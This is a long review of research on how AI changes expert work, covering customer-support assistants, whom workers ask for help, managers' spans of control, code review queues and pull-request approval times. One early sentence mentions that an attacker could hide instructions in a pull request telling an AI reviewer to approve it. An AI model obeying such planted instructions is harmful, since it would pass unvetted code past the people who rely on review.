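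People also have to decide whether a change is worth making. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those they asked, 71 percent said their reviews had shifted toward broader questions such as design and intent, and 56 percent said they worked harder to check that a change solves the right problem. One developer described an AI fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people normally view their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix.

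Developers in this study said AI made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it didn't find it easier to keep up with the volume. The tools may still save time, since people with the most to review may be the most likely to adopt them.

Someone also has to protect the AI reviewers from manipulation. Monperrus concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request telling the AI reviewer to approve it, and that no complete defense exists. Someone has to be accountable for mistakes, too. When LeadDev asked who is accountable if AI writes, reviews and merges a change, 48 percent named the person who requested it, and 14 percent named the person who approved it.

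CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company counts the defects in each engineer's work, and if an engineer skips review on risky changes, a person checks their later ones until the count improves. This lets experts concentrate on the exceptions, but the company learns which engineers need closer review only after their defects are found.

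## Do novices take fewer problems to experts, and do hierarchies flatten?

The view that AI frees experts depends on novices taking fewer problems to them and on firms then giving each expert more novices to support. In Xu and colleagues' model, AI can answer novices' questions, but checking the answers may use up the time saved, and spans of control may narrow before they widen. Many people who use AI at work say they ask colleagues less, but researchers have rarely counted the questions that reach experts. Managers' teams have been growing, but this may be partly because companies want to cut costs.

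### An assistant for customer support

The most detailed evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large company that sells business software. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat from small American businesses. A chat took about 40 minutes on average, most of it spent working out what was wrong. A manager coached each agent once a week, and dissatisfied customers could ask to speak to a manager.

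The assistant used GPT-3, an early large language model. The assistant's developer had trained the model further on the company's chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore it, and on average they followed 38 percent of its suggestions. When it had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion, which signaled to agents that they had to find the answer elsewhere, a signal they would not get from an assistant that always produces an answer.

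The rollout took place mainly in the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Only two people could train agents to use the tool, so members of the same team started at different times. The average share of a team with access rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent in January 2021. The staggered start let Brynjolfsson and colleagues use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among agents who had the assistant with the change over the same period among those who didn't. Managers chose who went first and might have picked their best people, but a small pilot with random assignment gave similar results.

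With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. The gain was 36 percent for the least skilled fifth of agents and close to zero for the most skilled fifth. Agents in their first month gained a lot, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The best agents' resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly, perhaps because they accepted suggestions when they could have written better answers themselves.

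The assistant shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the most common problems and 11 percent for the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle the common problems, and the assistant had few examples of the rarest ones to draw on. This fits Garicano's reading of the study, in which novices ask AI for help with harder problems.

Before the rollout, customers asked for a manager in about 6 percent of chats. With the assistant, this fell by almost a quarter, to about 4.5 percent, and the fall seems to have been largest for less skilled and less experienced agents. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on how often agents passed a chat to a manager, and they didn't measure how often agents asked a manager for advice.

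Managers probably gained less time than the figure suggests, because agents also handled about 15 percent more chats per hour. Requests for a manager therefore fell by only about 13 percent per hour of agents' work. Customers may have asked for a manager less often because the agents sounded more competent. The assistant made agents' English more fluent, and customers' messages became much friendlier. The share of problems that agents resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, too little to distinguish from no change.

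Some agents seem to have learned from the assistant. When the assistant was down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before the rollout, especially if they had followed its advice closely. Outages were rare, so this estimate is imprecise. If it is right, novices learned from the assistant as well as getting answers from it, and both would reduce the help they need from experts.

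In a newer field experiment at Alibaba, AI also helped weaker customer-service agents but not the strongest. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that with AI, the weakest fifth of agents responded about 12 percent faster and the middle fifth about 13 percent faster. The strongest fifth responded about 9 percent slower, and the share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. Those customers probably still had a problem, so AI may have moved some work to a second conversation.

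Customer support suits AI assistants unusually well, because companies record the conversations and customers keep asking the same questions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against extending their results to other occupations and AI systems. Their tool is also about six years old, and it only advised workers, who ran every conversation themselves.

### Whom people ask in other jobs

Anthropic (2025) studied its own staff, who were among the earliest heavy users of AI for software development. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many now took questions first to Claude, the company's AI model. One employee estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their questions went to Claude. Another said Claude had cut their dependence on their team by 80 percent, but that the remaining 20 percent was crucial and still went to colleagues. A senior engineer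 was sad that junior people asked them questions less often, but thought the junior people got better answers and learned faster.

This resembles the basic model, with AI answering the routine questions and people the harder ones. But about half reported that collaboration in their teams hadn't changed, and the percentages come from individual remarks, so they don't measure the whole company. The employee who gave the 80 to 90 percent figure also said they asked far more questions than before. Someone who asks five times as many questions and takes 80 percent of them to Claude would still ask colleagues the same number as before.

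Respondents volunteered, so the sample also probably overrepresents people with strong opinions about Claude. They also weren't anonymous to their employer, which sells the product. According to a later account from Anthropic in Fortune (2026), when two of its engineers pair up, they increasingly do so to see how the other uses AI tools rather than to work through a hard problem together.

Many workers outside software also ask AI first. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* describes a survey of more than 22,000 employees in ten regions. MyIQ, which sells intelligence tests and cognitive training, ran the survey in June and July 2026. Among regular AI users, 74 percent said they now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. Fifty-nine percent of workers said they ask colleagues for second opinions less often. These answers don't show how many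 questions shifted from colleagues to AI, or whether those questions would have gone to a senior colleague or a peer.

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) tests more directly whether AI causes the change. In it, 248 knowledge workers gave 2,444 ratings of short descriptions of work situations. They were less inclined to seek help from colleagues when the work involved AI, especially for brainstorming. The ratings measure what people expect to do, which may differ from what they do under a deadline.

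A much larger experiment found little change in how colleagues communicate, but it could easily have missed a fall in the questions they ask each other. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, meetings and documents. Access to Copilot cut the time people spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. People who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week.

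These regular users replied to about as many email conversations as before and spent about as much time in meetings. The estimates make a fall of more than about 6 percent in conversations unlikely. However, Dillon and colleagues counted conversations in which people answered a message they had received, so a question that a novice decided not to send would usually not affect the count. The study also didn't measure questions asked by chat message, in an unscheduled call or across a desk, and the researchers couldn't see what any message said.

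The median worker with access to Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it, so experts continued to get questions from everyone else. Even in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, an average of only 37 percent of close colleagues had access. The results are therefore weak evidence about a firm where every novice has an assistant.

AI can also make people turn to experts more. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026), a podcast summary of research, describes a randomized experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams, using AI that drew on the firm's own knowledge. Colleagues sought out specialists more, and the summary advises firms to watch for overload in these networks. People may have turned to specialists more because the AI helped them find out who knows what. In the basic theory, hierarchies exist partly because it is hard to match problems to the people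 who can solve them, so an AI that makes this easier could send problems straight to a specialist.

Enough people report asking colleagues less that some questions have almost certainly moved to AI. How much expert time this frees is less clear, because the quick questions probably move first. Suppose an expert gets 80 questions that take five minutes each and 20 that take half an hour. If AI answers all 80 quick ones, the expert gets 80 percent fewer questions but spends only 40 percent less time answering them. The basic model leaves out this difference because every request in it takes equally long.

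### Have managers' teams grown?

The average number of people reporting to an American manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, according to data from the polling company Gallup in Harter's *Span of Control*. The 2025 average is nearly 50 percent higher than in 2013, when Gallup first measured it.

The typical team has hardly changed, however, with the median still at five to six people and about two-thirds of managers having fewer than ten. According to Harter, the average rose largely because the share of managers leading teams of 25 or more grew by two percentage points, to 13 percent. If two managers in every hundred had caused the whole increase, each would have needed about 60 more people. Very large teams therefore strongly influence the average, which is of little use for understanding a law partner or engineering lead who supports six juniors.

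The timing doesn't clearly point to AI either. Gallup's figures imply an average of about eight people in 2013, so roughly 70 percent of the increase had happened by 2024. Growth was much faster in the latest year, when AI use was also spreading, but one year's change is weak evidence because the average depends on a few large teams.

Another difference is that Gallup counts the people who report to a manager, while the span in the models is the number of novices whose problems an expert helps to solve. In many firms these are different groups. A senior engineer may answer questions all day without managing anyone, and a manager may oversee 30 people who take their technical questions to someone else. A company can therefore remove managers while novices keep taking their questions to the same experts. It can also reduce the number of questions experts handle without changing who reports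 to whom.

Evidence of flatter firms predates the current wave of AI. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) used résumés and job postings to measure US firms' investment in AI and changes in their staff. They found that as firms invested in AI, the share of junior workers rose, while the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell. This matches what Bloom and colleagues found for factory software that gave workers easier access to information.

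But these firms also came to employ more people with degrees, especially in science and technology. If their junior workers knew more than before, each senior person could support more of them even if AI answered no questions. The firms that invested most also had more highly educated staff to begin with, so they may have differed from other firms in other ways too. Babina and colleagues wrote this version two months before ChatGPT came out, when AI was mostly used to make predictions from data, so their results can't show what happens when novices can ask an AI for help.

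More recent studies disagree about whether firms that adopt AI end up with more junior workers. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched spending data to workforce records for 21,559 US firms. At the firms that spent most heavily on AI, total employment grew by about 10 percent after adoption and entry-level employment by 12 percent, so the share of juniors rose slightly. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) instead finds that junior employment falls sharply when firms adopt generative AI, which would tend to narrow managers' spans of control.

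### AI or cost cutting

Companies can save money by employing fewer managers, whether or not AI reduces the need for them. Harter describes large employers that have removed layers of management and notes that Amazon has openly discussed cutting management roles to lower costs. He mentions AI only as a source of uncertainty about the future. An April 2026 Fortune article calls AI "both the cause and justification" for larger teams, but also cites a push to cut headcount. It says the average team has nearly doubled in size since 2013, although Gallup's own figure is an increase of nearly 50 percent.

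*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and management layers, cautions that reports of disappearing middle managers aren't evidence that AI caused the cuts. Growth, restructuring, the economy and other technologies can all change the number of layers.

The two explanations do predict different things:

| | AI answers novices' questions | The firm cuts managers to save money |
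|---|---|---|
| Questions per novice that reach experts | Fall before teams grow | Need not change |
| Where teams grow | Mainly in jobs where novices use AI heavily | Wherever the firm cuts managers |
| Time each expert spends helping | Falls at first, then recovers as the team grows | Rises with the size of the team |

Harter reports that more managers feel stressed and burned out than a few years ago and fewer are engaged in their work, which is indirect evidence about their workload. This fits cost cutting better than the simple explanation that AI gives managers time for larger teams. It doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because managers could be getting fewer questions but more AI work to check.

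Most managers also have work of their own, which takes a median of 40 percent of their time. In the basic model, an expert who could support 25 novices full time could support only 15 in the remaining 60 percent. Firms that give managers larger teams without reducing this work may overload them, even if AI answers many questions. Gallup found that managers who spend more than 40 percent of their time on their own work are less engaged, and that this gets worse as their teams grow.

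Cost cutting can also increase AI use. If a firm removes half of its managers, juniors may turn to AI because nobody else has time to help them. Higher AI use would then appear alongside more employees per manager, even though the cuts came first. To distinguish this from AI use leading to the cuts, researchers need to know the order of events at each firm.

### What experts no longer hear

Experts learn something about people from the questions they ask. If a junior accountant asks how to enter a refund in a way that assumes refunds are income, a senior colleague can correct the misunderstanding before it affects other accounts. An AI assistant may also notice the mistake, or it may just answer the question. Even if it corrects the accountant, the senior colleague doesn't learn that the accountant's other work needs a closer look.

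The delay could be considerable. Suppose a novice asks an expert ten questions a week, and each has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a particular misunderstanding. The expert has a 65 percent chance of noticing it in any week, and takes about a week and a half on average. If the novice takes eight of the ten questions to AI, the weekly chance falls to 19 percent and the average wait rises to more than five weeks. The wait could be longer if those eight are the simple ones, because simple questions often reveal the most basic misunderstandings.

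The basic model leaves out this loss and assumes that novices know when to ask. In Anthropic's interviews, a security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like a proposal from a talented junior engineer. It took experience to see the problem, so a novice might have used the solution without asking anyone.

Experts also use novices' questions to judge them. Zhao points out in *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* that asking a colleague for help can signal motivation and a willingness to learn. A novice who asks only AI doesn't send that signal, and a manager may not be able to tell them apart from one who has stopped learning. In MyIQ's survey, 46 percent of respondents said they know less about how their colleagues think and approach problems.

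Firms could recover some of this information from records of what people ask AI. If a dozen new employees ask an assistant about the same procedure, the instructions are probably unclear. But *AI-Induced Social Erosion* warns of pitfalls in making all AI use visible to a team. One likely problem is that novices ask AI some questions because no colleague will see them, and might stop asking if colleagues could. Managers could also hold regular conversations with employees. Harter recommends 15 to 30 minutes of feedback for each employee every week, which takes 3 to 6 hours with 12 people and 6.25 to 12.5 hours with 25. Wider spans make it harder to replace the lost questions with scheduled conversations.

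### Data that would settle the question

Researchers would need records of who asked whom for help, how long each request took and whether the problem was solved. Many firms already have some of this in support tickets, chat systems and records of transferred calls. The records would have to show each person's seniority, because a question between two novices takes no expert time. They would also have to include later corrections, since novices might ask fewer questions either because they know more or because they don't notice their mistakes.

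An experiment should give AI assistants to whole teams, chosen at random, and leave other teams without them for a while. When only one novice on a team has an assistant, the experts save little time, and the team has no reason to change its habits. Firms reorganize more slowly than people change whom they ask for help, so researchers would have to follow the teams for several years to learn whether the number of people each manager supervises changes. They would also have to record layoffs and budget cuts separately.

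The registered experiment *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, planned to run from July 2026 to February 2027, will compare people working alone and in teams, with and without AI. It will examine how AI changes collaboration with peers and supervisors, and how those changes affect learning and creative output. It could show whether people consult their supervisors less when they have AI, but a trial of under eight months is probably too short to show whether firms then assign more people to each manager.

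## Does AI output pile up at review?

Experts who get fewer questions from novices may still be busier if AI increases the amount of work they have to approve. In software, this work arrives as pull requests, whose approval times are easy to measure. Two large studies from 2026 find that developers with AI tools write much more code but finish only somewhat more software. One of them also finds that pull requests take more than 50 percent longer to get approved.

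### Why slightly more work can mean a much longer wait

Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 pull requests a day on average and gets 8. In the simplest model of a queue, where work arrives at random times and some reviews take longer than others, the average time from submission to completion is

1/(capacity − arrivals).

With 8 arrivals a day, this time is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If AI raises arrivals by 20 percent, to 9.6 a day, it becomes 1/(10 − 9.6), or 2.5 days. That is five times as long, although the reviewer can still handle all the work.

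This happens because a reviewer can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, when a backlog builds up. A reviewer with time for two extra reviews a day soon clears it, but one with time for only 0.4 takes days. Even if every review took equally long, irregular arrivals would still raise the average turnaround from 0.3 to 1.3 days. At 10 or more arrivals a day, the queue would keep growing.

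The models of knowledge hierarchies leave out this problem because firms in them can fill all of an expert's time. In the basic model, one expert supports 25 novices, who together bring ten requests per period. If the requests came at random, the expert would keep falling further behind. With 24 novices, a request would take 2.5 periods on average, and with 20, half a period. Firms that want quick answers have to leave their experts some free time, so their spans of control must be smaller than in the models.

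Lower-quality work also lengthens the queue. Suppose developers submit six new pull requests a day, and a quarter of all reviews end in a request for changes and another review. The reviewer then has 8 reviews a day. If that share rises to 37.5 percent, the reviewer has 9.6 a day, even though the number of new pull requests hasn't changed. The average total time a pull request spends waiting for or under review rises from 0.67 to 4 days.

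A long wait doesn't by itself reduce output, however. A reviewer who gets 9.6 pull requests a day and can handle 10 still finishes 9.6 a day. The firm gets less done only if pull requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, or if people react to the wait, for example by abandoning changes or starting fewer.

### From writing code to releasing software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much AI increases output at each stage of software development. It combines the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store code and work on it together, with Microsoft's internal data on who used its Copilot tools. It compares three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which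 take a task and return a finished pull request.

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They didn't compare developers within the same year because many who seemed not to use AI may have used it privately. The table shows the estimated increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For autonomous agents, the estimate counts only work the agents submitted themselves, as a share of the developer's previous output.

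| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests submitted | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

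The paper's headline figures, about 180 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases, match the last column. Each figure adds the effect on developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to the effects on developers who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group experienced the full increase. The commit figure also includes autonomous agents, but the release figure leaves out these agents, which can't publish a release themselves. For interactive agents alone, commits rose 109 percent and releases rose 20 percent.

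Most of this drop-off happens before a colleague reviews the code. With interactive agents, developers changed 741 percent more lines but submitted only 65 percent more pull requests. Agents tend to write longer code for the same purpose, and developers still have to turn it into coherent changes. Waiting for a colleague's approval could help explain the later drop, from 65 percent more pull requests to 20 percent more releases, but a release takes other work too. With autocomplete, pull requests rose by 11 percent and releases by 10 percent, so there was almost no drop at this point.

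The release estimates also cover far fewer people. Of about 17,300 developers who adopted the agent Claude Code, only 2,800 had published a release in the weeks before and were eligible for that comparison.

Reviewers' workload probably rose by less than these percentages suggest, because the study weights every developer equally. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 percent, but their combined output grows by 11 percent. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active.

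Some of the increase may also come from developers adopting a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who began using Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 percent increase in their commits. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the researchers treat 23 percent as the most that busy periods could explain.

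### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is zero, the two must come in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines, and extra bodies are useless without more engines. If it is above 1, enough code can make up for a shortage of human effort. They estimate it at 0.25, which is much closer to fixed proportions.

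If one stage produces A times as much as before and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage produces

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. The weight of 0.75 means that a 1 percent increase at one stage adds about 0.75 percent at the next. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Doubling the amount of code then raises output at the next stage by 43 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 59 percent, and even an unlimited amount would add hardly anything more. After five such stages, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent.

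Demirer and colleagues chose the 0.75 and the 0.25 to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with the first stage. Starting from autocomplete's effect on lines of code, the model gives 19 percent more pull requests and 9 percent more releases. The measured increases were 11 and 10 percent. With the same two values, the model predicts too few pull requests for both types of agent, because agents also help with later stages. They conclude that the bottleneck moves toward the end of the process as AI improves.

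They call the model highly stylized and its estimates suggestive. The model also holds human effort at each stage fixed, but a firm can move people from writing code to reviewing it.

### Waiting times inside firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measures how long pull requests wait. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work, and cover Jellyfish customers' coding, tasks, calendars and use of AI. According to Woodruff's (2026) blog post *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the paper's November 14 revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

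Chen and Stratton use difference-in-differences. Suppose approval takes 20 hours at two firms. One adopts AI agents, and its approval time rises to 33 hours, while the other's rises to 22 over the same months. Approval would probably have taken two hours longer at the first firm anyway, so the estimated effect of adoption is 11 hours rather than 13. Firms adopted agents at different times, so a late adopter can serve as a comparison until it adopts.

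This method works only if the firms would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the adoption date depends partly on how long security checks, legal approval and trials take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. But a firm may introduce agents along with new targets or new rules for review, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the effects of those changes.

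Firms that have already adopted AI can also distort the comparison. Suppose approval times rise by five hours at a new adopter and are still rising by the same amount at an early adopter. Comparing the two would show no effect, even though AI had slowed approval at both.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) got very different estimates of AI's effect at one software company depending on the comparison they used. With their basic method, they estimated that developers submitted about 42 percent more pull requests after adopting AI, but the increase was about 14 percent when they compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted. They argue that the lower figure understates an effect that grows as people use AI more.

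The results for AI agents changed considerably between the two versions of Chen and Stratton's paper:

| | Version of August 4 | Version of November 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved tasks | No significant change, and at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

In both versions, pull requests rise much more than finished tasks. But the November estimate for finished tasks is higher than the August maximum, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Agents may have become more useful in the extra months, or the change in the sample may have affected the result. In the November version, AI assistants, the earlier generation of tools, had essentially no effect on the number of finished tasks.

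In the November version, the time from submission to approval rises by 56.1 percent after firms adopt agents. Pull requests wait about 60 percent longer for a reviewer, and reviews take almost 60 percent longer once they start. Reviewers write 38.6 percent more comments per change.

These figures imply that work piles up. The average number of pull requests awaiting approval equals the number submitted per day times the average number of days each one takes to be approved. If submissions rise by 35.7 percent and approval time by 56.1 percent, the average number awaiting approval rises to about 2.1 times its earlier level.

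The pile would have grown much larger if firms had not put more effort into review. In the earlier example, 35.7 percent more pull requests would bring the reviewer 10.9 a day, more than the 10 they can handle. Capacity would have to grow to about 12 reviews a day for the time to rise by only 56 percent.

Chen and Stratton estimate that firms moved labor from coding to review, with coding labor falling by 22.7 percent and review labor rising by 43.4 percent. If the total of the two stayed the same, review's share rose from about a third to about half. A constant total is plausible because they found no significant change in employment in the August version of the paper.

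### Why finished work rises less than pull requests

The longer wait for review can't fully explain why firms submit 35.7 percent more pull requests but finish only 13.7 percent more tasks. Once a queue stops growing, as many pull requests leave it as enter it. The rest of the gap must come from pull requests that firms reject or abandon, or from tasks that now take more pull requests each.

Chen and Stratton's explanation is that AI lowers the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. In the August version, a larger share of changes needed revisions after firms adopted agents. They also checked whether tasks had become bigger, which would make a count of finished tasks misleading. They trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time.

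Woodruff concludes that reviewers are catching bad code and sending it back. The results fit his conclusion, but they would look much the same if developers had split the same work into more pull requests. He and his colleagues found no sign of splitting at their company, where the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, but this evidence comes from only one firm.

The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, and the estimate points to a slight fall. Together with the longer reviews, this suggests that these firms did not approve the extra code carelessly. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams do approve it carelessly, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

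But bug reports are an incomplete measure of quality, because they count only faults that somebody noticed and recorded. The paper also has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said AI-written code had caused outages at their company, which now requires senior approval for such code. A security flaw could also go unnoticed for longer than the study has followed these firms.

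### Why firms can't easily add reviewers

In the November version, the reviewer already knows the code in 82.8 percent of reviews. This may partly be habit, since a developer who can choose a reviewer will naturally ask someone familiar with that part of the program. But if the knowledge is necessary, a firm has many small review queues, each for the few people who know a particular part, rather than one large pool of reviewers.

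Pull requests wait longer when reviewers can't cover for each other. Suppose two reviewers can each handle 10 pull requests a day, but each knows only a different half of the code. If 9.6 pull requests a day concern one half and 6.4 the other, the average time to completion is 1.6 days. If both reviewers knew all of the code, the average would be 0.28 days. A new hire would shorten the wait only after learning the busy half.

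The basic model also starts from scarce expertise, but here the scarce knowledge is of one firm's code rather than a whole profession. A fairly junior developer who wrote the code may have this knowledge when a highly skilled newcomer does not. Firms can spread it by having people work on unfamiliar parts of the program, though those people work more slowly at first.

AI reviewers don't have to be scarce, and 79.1 percent of the firms have adopted AI review tools. But people still do most of the reviews and write most of the comments, perhaps because the tools miss many of the faults that people find. A pull request also still has to wait for a person unless the firm lets the tool approve it instead of only commenting on it.

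### A company that let AI do more of the reviewing

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in April 2026. By then, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

Without other changes, most reviewers could not have kept up. But the company merged 85 percent of pull requests, down from 91 percent, so most of the extra work got through. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Average review time rose by only about 12 percent when developers adopted AI, but He and colleagues measure it from the first human review, which leaves out the wait for a reviewer.

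This company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and placed no limits on its use, so it may not be typical. But it shows that a firm can avoid a long queue by requiring less human review. Its managers could not tell from the number of merged pull requests alone whether reviewers had become faster or the company was requiring less review.

The same problem affects waiting times. Woodruff points out that the time to approval falls if reviewers get smaller changes and better tests, but also if a firm approves more changes automatically. The firms Chen and Stratton studied seem to have accepted longer waits, which suggests they kept their standards. But firms that pay to track their engineering work may be better organized than most, as Woodruff also notes, and other firms may prefer to skip reviews.

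Jellyfish also has an interest in the subject, because it sells software for finding such delays. On its website, it calls Chen and Stratton "our collaborators". According to their paper, the company reviewed the manuscript only to check that it disclosed no proprietary information. The funding came from Harvard, the Schmidt Sciences foundation and a fellowship from the payments company Stripe. These ties are a reason to want the result repeated with other data, but there is no sign that they affected it. Demirer and colleagues partly meet that need. They find a similar gap between code and finished software in data from GitHub and Microsoft, which also sells AI coding tools.

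### How much faster review could be worth

Chen and Stratton also simulate the five years to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4 percent, to about 4.4 times its starting level. The difference is large because review comes after coding. Faster coding produces more changes to review, so once reviewers are fully busy, further improvements in coding add little to output.

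The simulation shows how much could depend on review, but it isn't a forecast of either outcome. Firms can redesign their work when one step delays the rest, and AI reviewers are likely to improve along with the agents that write code. Faster reviews are also less useful if they let more faults through. Woodruff worries that the prospect of a 341 percent gain will lead managers to weaken review while it still catches bad code.

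More software also has little value if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues found that Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before agents became common, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after that time rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

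The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have time to find and try them. Either way, faster review would not have brought these apps more users. This evidence concerns apps for the public, and software that a firm builds for its own staff may be more likely to be used.

### Other work that needs approval

There is little evidence yet on whether AI output piles up in other professions. The queue formula also applies to contracts that need a partner's approval or scans that need a radiologist's, as long as the work arrives irregularly and only a few people can approve it. But GitHub records when someone submits a change and when someone approves it, while a law firm may have no record of when a partner received a draft and started reading it. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields, because AI has advanced furthest in software.

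Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers more of the economy, with 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs, although hiring had slowed. The uses of AI they found most valuable often came with changes to jobs and to how the workplace was run. This fits the idea that firms have to change the steps around the one that AI speeds up, but interviews can't show how long work waits for approval.

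Book publishing is one field where authors can release work without an expert's approval. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Readers do the sorting that a publisher's editors would otherwise have done.

Deadlines may also hide the problem in some professions. A pull request can usually wait another day, but a court filing or an audit report often can't. If AI doubles the number of drafts a partner must approve by Friday, the partner will probably spend less time on each one, and no queue will form. Researchers studying these fields would therefore need to measure how long each check takes as well as how long work waits for one.

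## Does the extra checking fall on senior people?

When firms adopt AI agents, their developers spend more of their time on review, but firm-wide totals don't show which developers do the reviewing. In Xu and colleagues' model, experts have to check any AI work that novices couldn't have done themselves. In real teams, people of equal rank can also review each other's changes, and some projects can refuse part of the work.

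The best evidence comes from open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change and a small group of experienced maintainers, called core developers, decides what to merge. Two studies of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, seem to contradict each other. In one, core developers reviewed more and coded less after Copilot arrived. In the other, maintainers who got Copilot shifted from managing their projects toward coding.

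### Core developers at Microsoft's projects

GitHub launched a preview of Copilot in June 2021 that officially supported five programming languages: Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go. Researchers used difference-in-differences to compare 1,660 Microsoft projects in these languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java, C# and C++, from about a year before the launch to about a year after. Microsoft owns GitHub, and its employees were among the few people with access to the preview.

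In the supported languages, the launch raised the amount of code added by about 18 percent and the number of pull requests by about 4 percent. Rework, measured as the number of commits developers added to a pull request after submitting it, rose by 2.4 percent for a given number of pull requests.

They then followed 1,699 developers. They classed the quarter with the most commits before the launch as core developers and the rest as peripheral. The table shows the estimated effects.

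| Activity before the launch | Commits | Pull requests submitted | Pull requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter (core) | −19.3% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

The least active developers increased their output the most, while only core developers seem to have taken on more reviewing. The data are compatible with anything from a 1 percent fall in their reviews to a 14 percent rise. It is more certain that core developers reviewed in more projects than before, with an estimated increase of about 5 percent.

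The extra reviews can't explain most of the fall in core developers' own coding. Before Copilot, the average core developer made 976 commits and did 166 reviews a year. The researchers calculate that after Copilot, each did about 10 more reviews and made 164 fewer commits a year. If the extra reviews caused the whole drop, each one would have taken as much time as 16 commits. Reviews may have become longer, which the study didn't measure, but probably not by that much.

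Part of the fall in core developers' output may be due to chance. Suppose two developers both average 80 commits a year, but in the first year one happens to make 100 and the other 60. The study would count the first as core and the second as peripheral. If both return to 80 in the second year, the core developer's output falls by 20 percent and the peripheral developer's rises by a third, even if AI had no effect.

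The study's equations compare core developers with everyone in the other languages. Comparing core developers with equally active developers in those languages would cancel out any return to normal output, because both groups would show it. A return to normal would produce a steady slide like the one in the table, from +43.5 to −19.3 percent.

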